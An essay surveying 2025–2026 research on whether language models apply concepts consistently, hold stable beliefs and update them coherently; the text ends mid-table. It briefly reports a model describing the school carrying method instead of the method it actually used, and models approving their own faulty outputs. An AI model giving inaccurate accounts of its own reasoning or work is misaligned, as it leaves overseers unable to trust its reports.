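*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work on people. An exam can test whether someone understands a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly, write faulty haikus and misjudge other people's, so a single question about the definition is enough to reveal the mistake.

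To put this formally, let an interpretation $f$ of a concept assign 1 to valid uses and 0 to invalid ones. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

This guarantee covers only human interpretations. A language model's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, in which case the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

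The study tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all far behind today's best. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
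|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets set constraints | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(The published rates for judging examples are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 100%.)

Some of these tasks require much more than understanding the concept. One asks for a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A good student could easily get that wrong on the first try. For the psychological biases, models had to agree with the majority of three psychologists about posts from a Reddit forum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with them about 31% of the time, though it always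 wrote and edited examples of the biases correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples rather than a test of people.

Their rhyme example is much harder to explain away. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. These answers don't fit a person who misunderstood the scheme, who would have explained it wrongly, or one with a poor ear for rhyme, who would have accepted "soft".

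### Stable misunderstanding or conflicting notions

A model that misapplies a concept may have a stable but wrong notion of it, or several notions that conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was a true example. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2% and o3-mini in 1.5%.

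They conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain the results of DeepSeek-R1, which failed 52% of the editing tasks but hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples. It either had a stable misunderstanding or found the tasks difficult for some other reason. The consistency test is also fairly easy to pass, because a model asked for something that isn't a haiku can write a paragraph of prose.

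A second, automated procedure produced more disagreement. Each model took questions it had answered correctly from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, wrote five related questions for each, answered them and then graded its answers. In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Across models, about 31% of grades were not what they should have been, and even o3-mini's rate was 33%.

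Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also fail to notice its own errors. But each model also had to grade answers it had deliberately altered to contain a subtle error. If an altered answer was still acceptable, the model would lose a point for correctly grading it as acceptable. Some of the disagreements may therefore be failures to introduce an error.

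### Several partial capacities

In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognise the error, so it had more than a façade of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that it had several partly separate capacities. They describe a language model as a large collection of mechanisms that work in parallel, vary in reliability and add their results to a shared internal state. Explaining a rhyme scheme, following it and checking it may each depend on a different combination of mechanisms. GPT-4o may have lacked the mechanism it needed to finish the poem, failed to activate it or applied it incorrectly, or other mechanisms may have outweighed it.

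Queloz and Beckmann's best evidence that this can happen comes from the model trained to give directions around Manhattan, which seemed to have learned only local rules. They report that they and a colleague recovered a faithful map of Manhattan from the model's activations. On unfamiliar routes, the model recorded its position on the map too weakly, and noise then led it to make illegal turns. In another study they describe, a model failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

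Agreement is also weaker evidence because a model's explanation can match its answer without describing how the model reached it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was around 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which also gives 95 but isn't the method it had used.

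To explain the rhyme failure, researchers would first have to check whether the model represents the sound of "out" when it chooses the last word of the third line. If it does, they could strengthen that representation and see whether the model ends the line with something like "shout". Success would suggest that the knowledge was there but didn't control the output. Finding no such representation would support the potemkin reading, but only weakly, because a model can do the same task with different sets of mechanisms and the researchers may have missed one. GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outsiders would need to find a similar failure in an open model. An easier test is to let the model draft and revise the poem before answering. If it then gets the rhyme right, it may have had too little opportunity to use what it knew the first time.

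Without such tests, the polyphonic account is almost too easy to defend, since one can always suppose that a model that failed had a sound mechanism but something else outweighed it. Explaining every contradiction by adding another fragment of belief has the same weakness. Queloz and Beckmann do limit the account by counting a model as understanding what it is doing only when sound mechanisms control the output. By that definition, GPT-4o didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft". They also agree with Mancoridis and colleagues that a good explanation doesn't guarantee a good performance. The remaining disagreement is about whether GPT-4o had usable knowledge of how to follow the rhyme scheme, and its answers alone aren't enough to resolve it.

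### Models that approve their own work

A model that applies its concepts consistently would seem safer to use, especially if it has to check its own output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig put this to the test with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Ten models took 12 kinds of test covering 491 concepts. In each, a model produced something to a specification and then, in a new call, judged or solved what it had produced. If the agreement rate is $C$ and chance would give $p$, the score is

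$$\frac{C-p}{1-p},$$

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Even strong models failed some of these tests. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, hardly better than chance, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. A model that answers well can still score low if it mistakenly leaves a correct option in the list and then chooses it.

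The researchers then compared consistency with how often each model repeated known errors for each medical concept. The errors came from MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of language model errors confirmed by physicians. After adjusting for performance on ordinary medical exam questions, the researchers found that more consistent models repeated more of the errors. They estimate that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher than another's has about 25% higher odds of repeating an error. If the less consistent model repeats 30% of the errors, the more consistent one would repeat about 35%.

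This is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern appears almost entirely in differences between models, and only ten models were compared. Most of the link also depends on one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then assesses it. Many of the confirmed medical errors are similarly incomplete, such as broadly correct advice that leaves out a safety warning.

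A tendency to answer "yes" could explain both results. On many of the tests, the model counts as consistent if it answers "yes" when asked whether its output meets the specification. This applies even to deliberately invalid examples, because the question is then whether the example is invalid. A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on these tests, even after the correction for chance. It might also be more likely to let a medical error pass. The potemkin study avoided this problem by asking the same question about true and false examples, so always answering "yes" would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself more than any other model in that study, but it scored nearly perfectly on several of the newer tests. The form of the question may explain much of this difference, though the two studies also used different concepts. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge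 that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve.

Their results don't support the idea that the more consistent of two models knows more. They also found that, within a single model, greater consistency on a concept didn't predict fewer errors on it. The second finding matters more here, because people who infer knowledge from consistent answers usually do so for one model and one subject at a time. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to use consistency instead of checking the answers. A model can be consistent because it reliably makes the same mistake, as with the unanimous errors that Tan and colleagues counted.

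None of this shows that making a particular model more consistent would make it worse. *Position* (2026), which favours training models for self-consistency, argues that developers should evaluate groups of related answers together, and that they can often do so without knowing the truth. That could work, but when Elazar and colleagues trained a BERT model only for agreement, it lost most of its accuracy, which suggests that developers would still need some other source of truth in the training.

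### Facts in reverse

A model that has learned a fact should be able to use it in reverse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn that the Danube's longest tributary is the Tisza, but be unable to say which river's longest tributary is the Tisza.

The original fact has to answer the reversed question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) calls "A is B" a misleading shorthand for this reason. "The Danube is a river" is true, but if someone asks for the name of a river, "the Danube" is only one of many correct answers.

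A model that shows the reversal curse may still store each fact only once. A phone book sorted by name lists each number once, but it is nearly useless for finding out who owns a number. A model could likewise have a single record of the Tisza that it can retrieve only when asked about the Danube.

Researchers now have several ways to reduce the problem. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, show it less than models that only predict the next word. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for next-word models. This work focuses on training methods, so it provides little evidence of how often today's largest assistants fail at reversals.

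Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such remedies change inside a model. On four sets of reversal problems, they compared two training methods that hide words and have the model restore them. Reversal worked only if the training explicitly made the model predict the item that comes first in the original statement. In the Danube example, the model would have to practise filling in "Danube" from the rest of the sentence. Distances between internal representations and the results of simple probes suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

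So a model can answer correctly in both directions without drawing both answers from a single record of the fact. Its answers agree for much the same reason as those of Block's conversation machine, whose programmers had written both entries. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* suggests that full consistency may be hard for current models because next-word prediction teaches links in only one direction. Training can apparently add the missing links, but it may have to add them one by one.

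### Predicting and combining answers

Chen and colleagues tested two further relations between a model's answers. One is hypothetical consistency, a model's ability to predict what it would answer to another prompt. Suppose a model answers 398 when asked for 17 × 24, although the right answer is 408. If someone instead asks, "What would you answer if I asked you for 17 × 24?", a hypothetically consistent model still answers 398, because the question is about its own answer and not the correct product.

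In this example, only a wrong answer is very informative, because a model that always multiplies correctly could ignore the words "What would you answer", work out the product and answer 408 both times. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing how models continue a text, which has no correct answer. They gave each model a randomly chosen passage from a Wikipedia article, or the first turn of a conversation, and five possible continuations of up to six words: the model's own, three from other models and one from the original text. The three smaller GPT-3 models picked their own continuation no more often than the 20% expected from guessing. The largest, davinci-003, picked its own 26% to 31% of the time for Wikipedia and 30% to 37% for conversations.

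Those models are now very old, but the problem persists. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in different circumstances. Its remedy is to let the model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. Other researchers have had some success training models to predict their own behaviour.

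Compositional consistency concerns problems with several steps. Replacing one step with the model's own answer to it shouldn't change the final result. Take (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), and suppose a model makes one mistake:

| Prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 |
| 6 / 2 | 3 |
| (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) | 9 |
| 6 + (6 / 2) | 9 |
| (2 × 3) + 3 | 12 |

The model is consistent when 6 replaces 2 × 3, since the total stays at 9. It is inconsistent when 3 replaces 6 / 2, so its compositional consistency rate on this problem is 50%.

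Chen and colleagues ran this test on 400 expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of brackets. Even GPT-4 was consistent less than half the time. GPT-4 and davinci-003 were both consistent less than 65% of the time when translating questions about US geography into a formal query language. The models had to answer immediately, which makes long arithmetic very difficult, and consistency rose almost linearly with accuracy. The arithmetic results may therefore mostly show that the models couldn't do long calculations without writing down the steps.

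The scoring rule also treats some coherent behaviour as inconsistent. A model that believes 2 × 3 is 5 and uses this everywhere would give 8 for the whole expression and 8 again for 5 + (6 / 2). These answers fit together, and a consistent error like this is better evidence of a shared internal source than a string of correct answers. But Chen and colleagues require the answer to the smaller step to be correct, so they count this case as a failure. This requirement makes little difference to their arithmetic results, where the smaller step was correct in 90% of the inconsistencies and the total changed anyway. In the geography task, however, the smaller step was wrong in about 41% of the inconsistencies.

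### One problem in two settings

A model that reasons from general principles should be able to apply them to a new setting with the same structure. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this with questions about other people's beliefs and desires. They tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024.

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. In MovieWorld, the character is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The films are action, romance or both, and their screening times overlap, so the character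 can see only one. Every situation in one setting has a counterpart in the other, giving 243 pairs.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with a simple rule-based model of how people reason about such choices. In that model, Jason walks to the basket only if he believes that the basket contains something he likes and the box does not.

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matched the rule-based model | 87% | 60% |
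| GPT-4o predicted the nearer or earlier option | 74% | 45% |
| Score for always predicting that option | 85% | 85% |

Muchovej and colleagues take GPT-4o's 87% in ContainerWorld as a sign that the model might have a coherent theory of how people choose. But a program that always answered "box" would have scored 85%. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o did much worse than a program that always picked the earlier film.

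The two settings aren't quite equivalent, though. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box containing both fruits, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. A fan of both genres might also wait for a film that combines them. These cases make up about 15% of the situations, while GPT-4o departed from the rule-based model in 40%, so they can explain only part of the drop.

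If GPT-4o had used its own, less human theory in both settings, its predictions should at least have matched across them, but their correlation was only 0.48. Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task by telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking for the beliefs or desires behind it. Its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18). GPT-4o may have had a general way of working out what people believe, but not what they want.

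The last test checks whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are consistent within one setting. Suppose GPT-4o learns that Jason walked to the basket, and infers that he likes both fruits and thinks there are apples in the box. If it then predicts that a person with those beliefs and tastes would open the box, its inference doesn't explain what Jason did. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs and desires together, its predictions from those inferences matched the original action 56% of the time in ContainerWorld, where random inferences would give a match about 50% of the time. In MovieWorld, they matched 89% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which seems too strong for MovieWorld. There were only 18 such questions in each setting, but GPT-4o seems to have been more consistent with itself where it agreed less with the model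 of human reasoning. It may have been applying a fairly stable rule about films that differs from the one people use.

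## Whether one degree of belief predicts many answers

Most of the tests so far compare two answers at a time. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that one number should help predict everything the model says and does about the matter, including its answers to new questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, tests this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The approach is interpretationist, meaning that it judges an attributed belief only by how well the belief predicts behaviour.

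### Sixteen answers and one number

The study uses 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's age, medical history and habits and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result. Each case involves a yes/no fact that the model isn't shown.

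Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs on every case:

| Kind of output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | State the probability that this patient has kidney disease |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
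| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary screening |

The last three kinds have matching thresholds. A bet that wins $r$ points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above $1/(r+1)$, and the same threshold applies when missing a case is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm. With $r$ set to 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

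They then suppose that behind each case is a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that the 16 outputs are related only through $z$. For a yes/no decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" follows

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ turns a probability into log odds. The constant $\alpha_j$ makes a "yes" to prompt $j$ more or less likely in general, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" and "no" when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, so that value of $z$ is its decision threshold. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$ itself, which keeps $z$ on the scale of a probability.

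These equations have to be simple for the test to be informative. Thirteen yes/no decisions can turn out in 8,192 ways, and sufficiently complicated equations could account for any behaviour by giving each pattern its own value of $z$. Requiring a "yes" to become more likely as $z$ rises keeps $z$ recognisable as a belief. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and, separately, two hidden numbers per case. Neither version predicted noticeably better, so one number seems to be enough for these tasks.

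Take a patient to whom the model gives a 60% chance of having kidney disease, and offer it the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. On average the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so a model that declines it seems to contradict itself. But it may simply be cautious about bets. This table shows how often two imaginary models would accept, both with $\beta = 3$:

| Degree of belief | Threshold at 33%, as the bet implies | Threshold at 65% |
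|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 35% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 91% |

The cautious model usually declines the bet at 60%, which is a mistake if the only goal is to maximize points. Its bets still depend on the same degree of belief as its stated probabilities, and anyone who had seen it bet on other patients could have predicted the refusal. If $\beta$ were close to zero, the model would accept or decline regardless of the probability it stated, and no single degree of belief would predict both answers.

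### Predicting answers it hasn't seen

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants for each model and domain from about four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they hid all 13 decisions, worked out the likely values of $z$ from the three probability reports and predicted the decisions. They also predicted the reports from the decisions in the same way. The main score is concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

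For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower.

In a harder test, they left out one whole way of putting the decision, such as the bets, and predicted it from a model fitted only to the other two. This requires an equation that works for any threshold $\tau$ named or implied in the prompt:

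$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)].$$

They also fitted the predictor on two domains and tested it on the third. Its predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones. The accurate predictions for the strongest models are good evidence that $z$ works like a belief, because a predictor that had only learned how a model answers one kind of prompt could not predict its answers to another kind. Weaker models often resembled the cautious model in the table and required a higher probability when a decision was framed as a bet. Such effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

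The probability a model gives when asked for one directly was a good measure of $z$. For the best models, it accounted for over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

### The model's belief or the case itself

All 16 prompts contain the same patient profile. Any competent reader would think kidney disease more likely in a 70-year-old with diabetes than in a healthy 25-year-old, and would also be more willing to screen the older patient and to bet that they have the disease. If one doctor stated the probabilities and another made the decisions, the first doctor's numbers would predict the second's decisions quite well, even though the two have separate minds. So $z$ may only summarise the input. Its success would then show that the model reads patient profiles sensibly every time, which does not require a belief that persists between prompts.

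As one control, an experimenter could compute $z$ from GPT-5.6 Terra's probability reports and use it to predict the decisions of GLM-5, another of the nine models. If concordance were 0.90 with GLM-5's own reports and 0.89 with Terra's, nearly all the predictive power would come from the cases. If it fell to 0.75 with Terra's reports, GLM-5's answers would have something in common that the case alone doesn't explain.

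The most useful cases for this would be those where the models disagree. Suppose most models give a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease and GLM-5 gives 60%. If GLM-5 also accepts bets on this patient that the others decline, its answers probably share a source inside GLM-5, for the same reason that an unusual mistake made twice is better evidence than a correct answer given twice. (The source might still be a habit, such as giving too much weight to age, that the model applies afresh in each call.)

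In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning also predicted each other better than they predicted answers that followed a different one, sometimes by a large margin.

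So $z$ contains more than the case description, and part of it arises during the run and isn't stored in the weights. But the reasoning is also text that can influence every later answer. If a symptom is described there as "a strong warning sign", a different model reading the same words might raise its estimate too. To test this, the experimenter would have to give the second model the first model's reasoning along with the case.

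### What the stated probability leaves out

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information it uses to decide. They gave four medical diagnosis tasks, with 200 patients each, to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning and with very little. Each model stated the probability of illness in one context and, in another, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred.

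Their main test doesn't require knowing what the model is trying to achieve. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If the stated probability contains all the relevant information behind its decisions, those 20 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 80. If instead 12 of the 20 (60%) are ill but only 18 of the 80 (22.5%), the decisions contain information about the patients that the stated probability doesn't.

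All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by a small amount. Compared with using the stated probability alone, also using the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test checks whether decisions move steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one, which involved Llama.

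These failures are compatible with a single degree of belief. A stated probability and a decision are both noisy readings of $z$. If a model's degree of belief is 40% but it states 30%, its decision may still reflect the 40% and so add information that the stated probability lacks. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this because it doesn't treat the stated probability as the belief itself.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's risk should equal the average of the risks the model would assign after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each possibility is. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a patient is over 60, and puts the risk of heart disease at 30% if so and 10% if not, it should put the overall risk at 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. The models typically missed this equality by much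 more than a standard statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can apparently act on its degrees of belief fairly reliably even when they break the rules of probability.

### Coherent in one conversation, incoherent across several

A person whose probabilities don't fit together is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but are certain to lose money in total. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events, using ten scenarios for each of three rules. These are some of the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro gave when every question came in a new conversation:

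| Rule | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It doesn't: 88% |
| A more demanding event can't be likelier | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Rewordings get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

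Someone who accepted the two Taiwan forecasts as fair prices would pay 0.35 for one bet and 0.88 for the other. Exactly one of the bets pays out 1, so they would lose 0.23 whatever China did.

When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, with the earlier answers in view, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. The older Qwen2.5 32B also improved markedly.

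The figure for separate conversations is probably too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A model that randomly gives an event either 30% or 35%, and its negation either 65% or 70%, would break the rule half the time through noise of a few points. Some rewordings also change the meaning. One pair asks whether courts will "block" certain postal voting restrictions and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But noise of a few points doesn't explain the Taiwan forecasts, which add up to 123%.

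Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent common representation to apply them to. Copying from earlier answers explains the pattern well. Once "35%" is in the conversation, a model can get the probability of the negation by subtracting it from 100%, without using any information about China or Taiwan. It can answer a rewording by repeating the number, and a question with stricter conditions by choosing a slightly lower one. In separate conversations, the model has no earlier answer to copy. The weights are the same in both settings, so if one stored degree of belief had produced the coherent answers, it should also have made the separate answers more coherent.

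The model may also form a belief at the start of a conversation and express it in all its later answers. An experimenter could test this by replacing the model's "35%" with "80%" before asking about the negation. A model that then answered 20% would be deriving its answer from the edited text.

Answers from separate contexts can be as incoherent as these and still as predictable as Smolin and Wilder found, partly because predictions can succeed despite larger errors. If the model gives two patients risks of 10% and 80%, an error of 20 points doesn't change which patient has the higher risk, but it does break a rule about exact sums. The prompts are also different. A patient profile supplies the same evidence every time, whereas a bare question about Taiwan leaves the model to come up with its own. If predictability depends on evidence in the prompt, that supports the suspicion that $z$ is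 largely a summary of the input.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and observed its probabilities settle as its answers accumulated. The model's earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't move in any predictable direction. If it gives option A 60% now, its expected probability for A ten answers later should also be 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

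Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When Kim and colleagues first added five answers that the model had given in separate calls, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that a list of past answers tells the model how uncertain it is. A list of five identical answers makes the same answer likely again, while a mixed list keeps several options open. On this account, the text stabilises the model's probabilities. (Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that the model has become one, as they acknowledge.)

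### A secret that nobody writes down

A model can't rely on copying when it has to stick to something that isn't in the text. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model played a version of twenty questions. It secretly chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten things such as animals, and another model tried to identify the choice with yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which item it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the main game.

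The drift rate is how often the named item changed from one turn to the next. The last two columns give the share of games in which another model found a contradiction among the spoken answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Drift, numbers | Drift, things | Contradictions, numbers | Contradictions, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
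| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 | 81 | 41 |

All three models changed their secret at least once in every game. Even so, GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its answers, and Claude hardly ever did. DeepSeek often did, so models that change their secret don't always give consistent answers.

A model can give consistent answers in a guessing game without having chosen a secret number. Say the options are 12, 35, 48 and 77, and the model answers that its number is even. If asked for the number at that point, it might name 12. Instead, it is asked whether the number is above 40, and it answers "yes". It would now have to name 48, but its two answers don't conflict, because 48 fits both. To stay consistent, the model only has to check that each new answer leaves at least one number that also fits the earlier answers, which are all in the text.

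The way these models work doesn't make this inevitable. A model processes the opening instructions the same way on every turn, so it could in principle compute the same number each time without writing it down.

The drift rates depend heavily on the question used to measure them. If a model has not already chosen an item, asking which one it chose makes it choose on the spot, so "drift" may be the wrong word. Claude's 100% rate is also higher than the 90% expected from picking one of ten numbers at random each turn, so something about the question may have pushed the model towards a new number. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that having the model name its choice by an index from 0 to 9 is artificial.

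They also trained Qwen2.5 14B on the number game in different ways. Penalising changes in the hidden choice cut its drift rate from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained contradictions. Ordinary training on the model's answers about its choice lowered the drift rate only slightly, to 32%, but cut the share of games with contradictions from 100% to 14%. Even within one model, then, the steadiness of the hidden choice and the consistency of the answers changed largely independently.

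### How beliefs respond to new evidence

A degree of belief should also change according to Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of being ill, and gives a test an 80% chance of being positive if the patient is ill and a 20% chance if the patient is healthy. After a positive result, the probability of illness should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If the model gives 50% instead, its answers are inconsistent.

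In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured gaps of this kind for several ways of giving evidence to a model. With some, the models' updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on practical tasks than the exact Bayesian calculation. In the example, it would do better if about half of the patients with a positive result were ill. Chen, Jörke and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. The better direct answer also seems unlikely to have come from the same faulty numbers as the calculation.

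Larger models may do better at this, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger pre-trained models update more coherently. Reasoning also helps. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tests, a model had to identify an invented protein from a measurement, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B gave the two remaining candidates 64% and 36% without reasoning, and the correct 97% and 3% with it.

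Two beliefs can also have the same strength now but respond differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads $k$ times in $n$ tosses, and had no idea of its bias beforehand, should give heads on the next toss a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Each of these observers starts at 50%:

| Tosses seen so far | Probability now | After 16 more tosses with 12 heads | After 16 more tosses with 4 heads |
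|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 8 heads in 16 | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 32 heads in 64 | 50% | 55% | 45% |

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave models either a full record of tosses or a summary of the counts, such as 32 heads in 64 tosses. These are the same evidence, so they should have the same weight. To measure it, they varied the share of heads in the old evidence and in $m$ new tosses, and estimated how strongly the final answer depended on each. If $a$ is the effect of the old share and $S$ the effect of the new one, the weight is

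$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

If the old share has twice the effect of the new one and there are 16 new tosses, the old evidence counts as 32 observations.

Li and colleagues tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B were the two changes similar, but not when the question changed. The table shows how much weight that model and two larger ones gave to 64 observations when asked to estimate either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance of heads on the next toss.

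| Model | Next 100, record | Next 100, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
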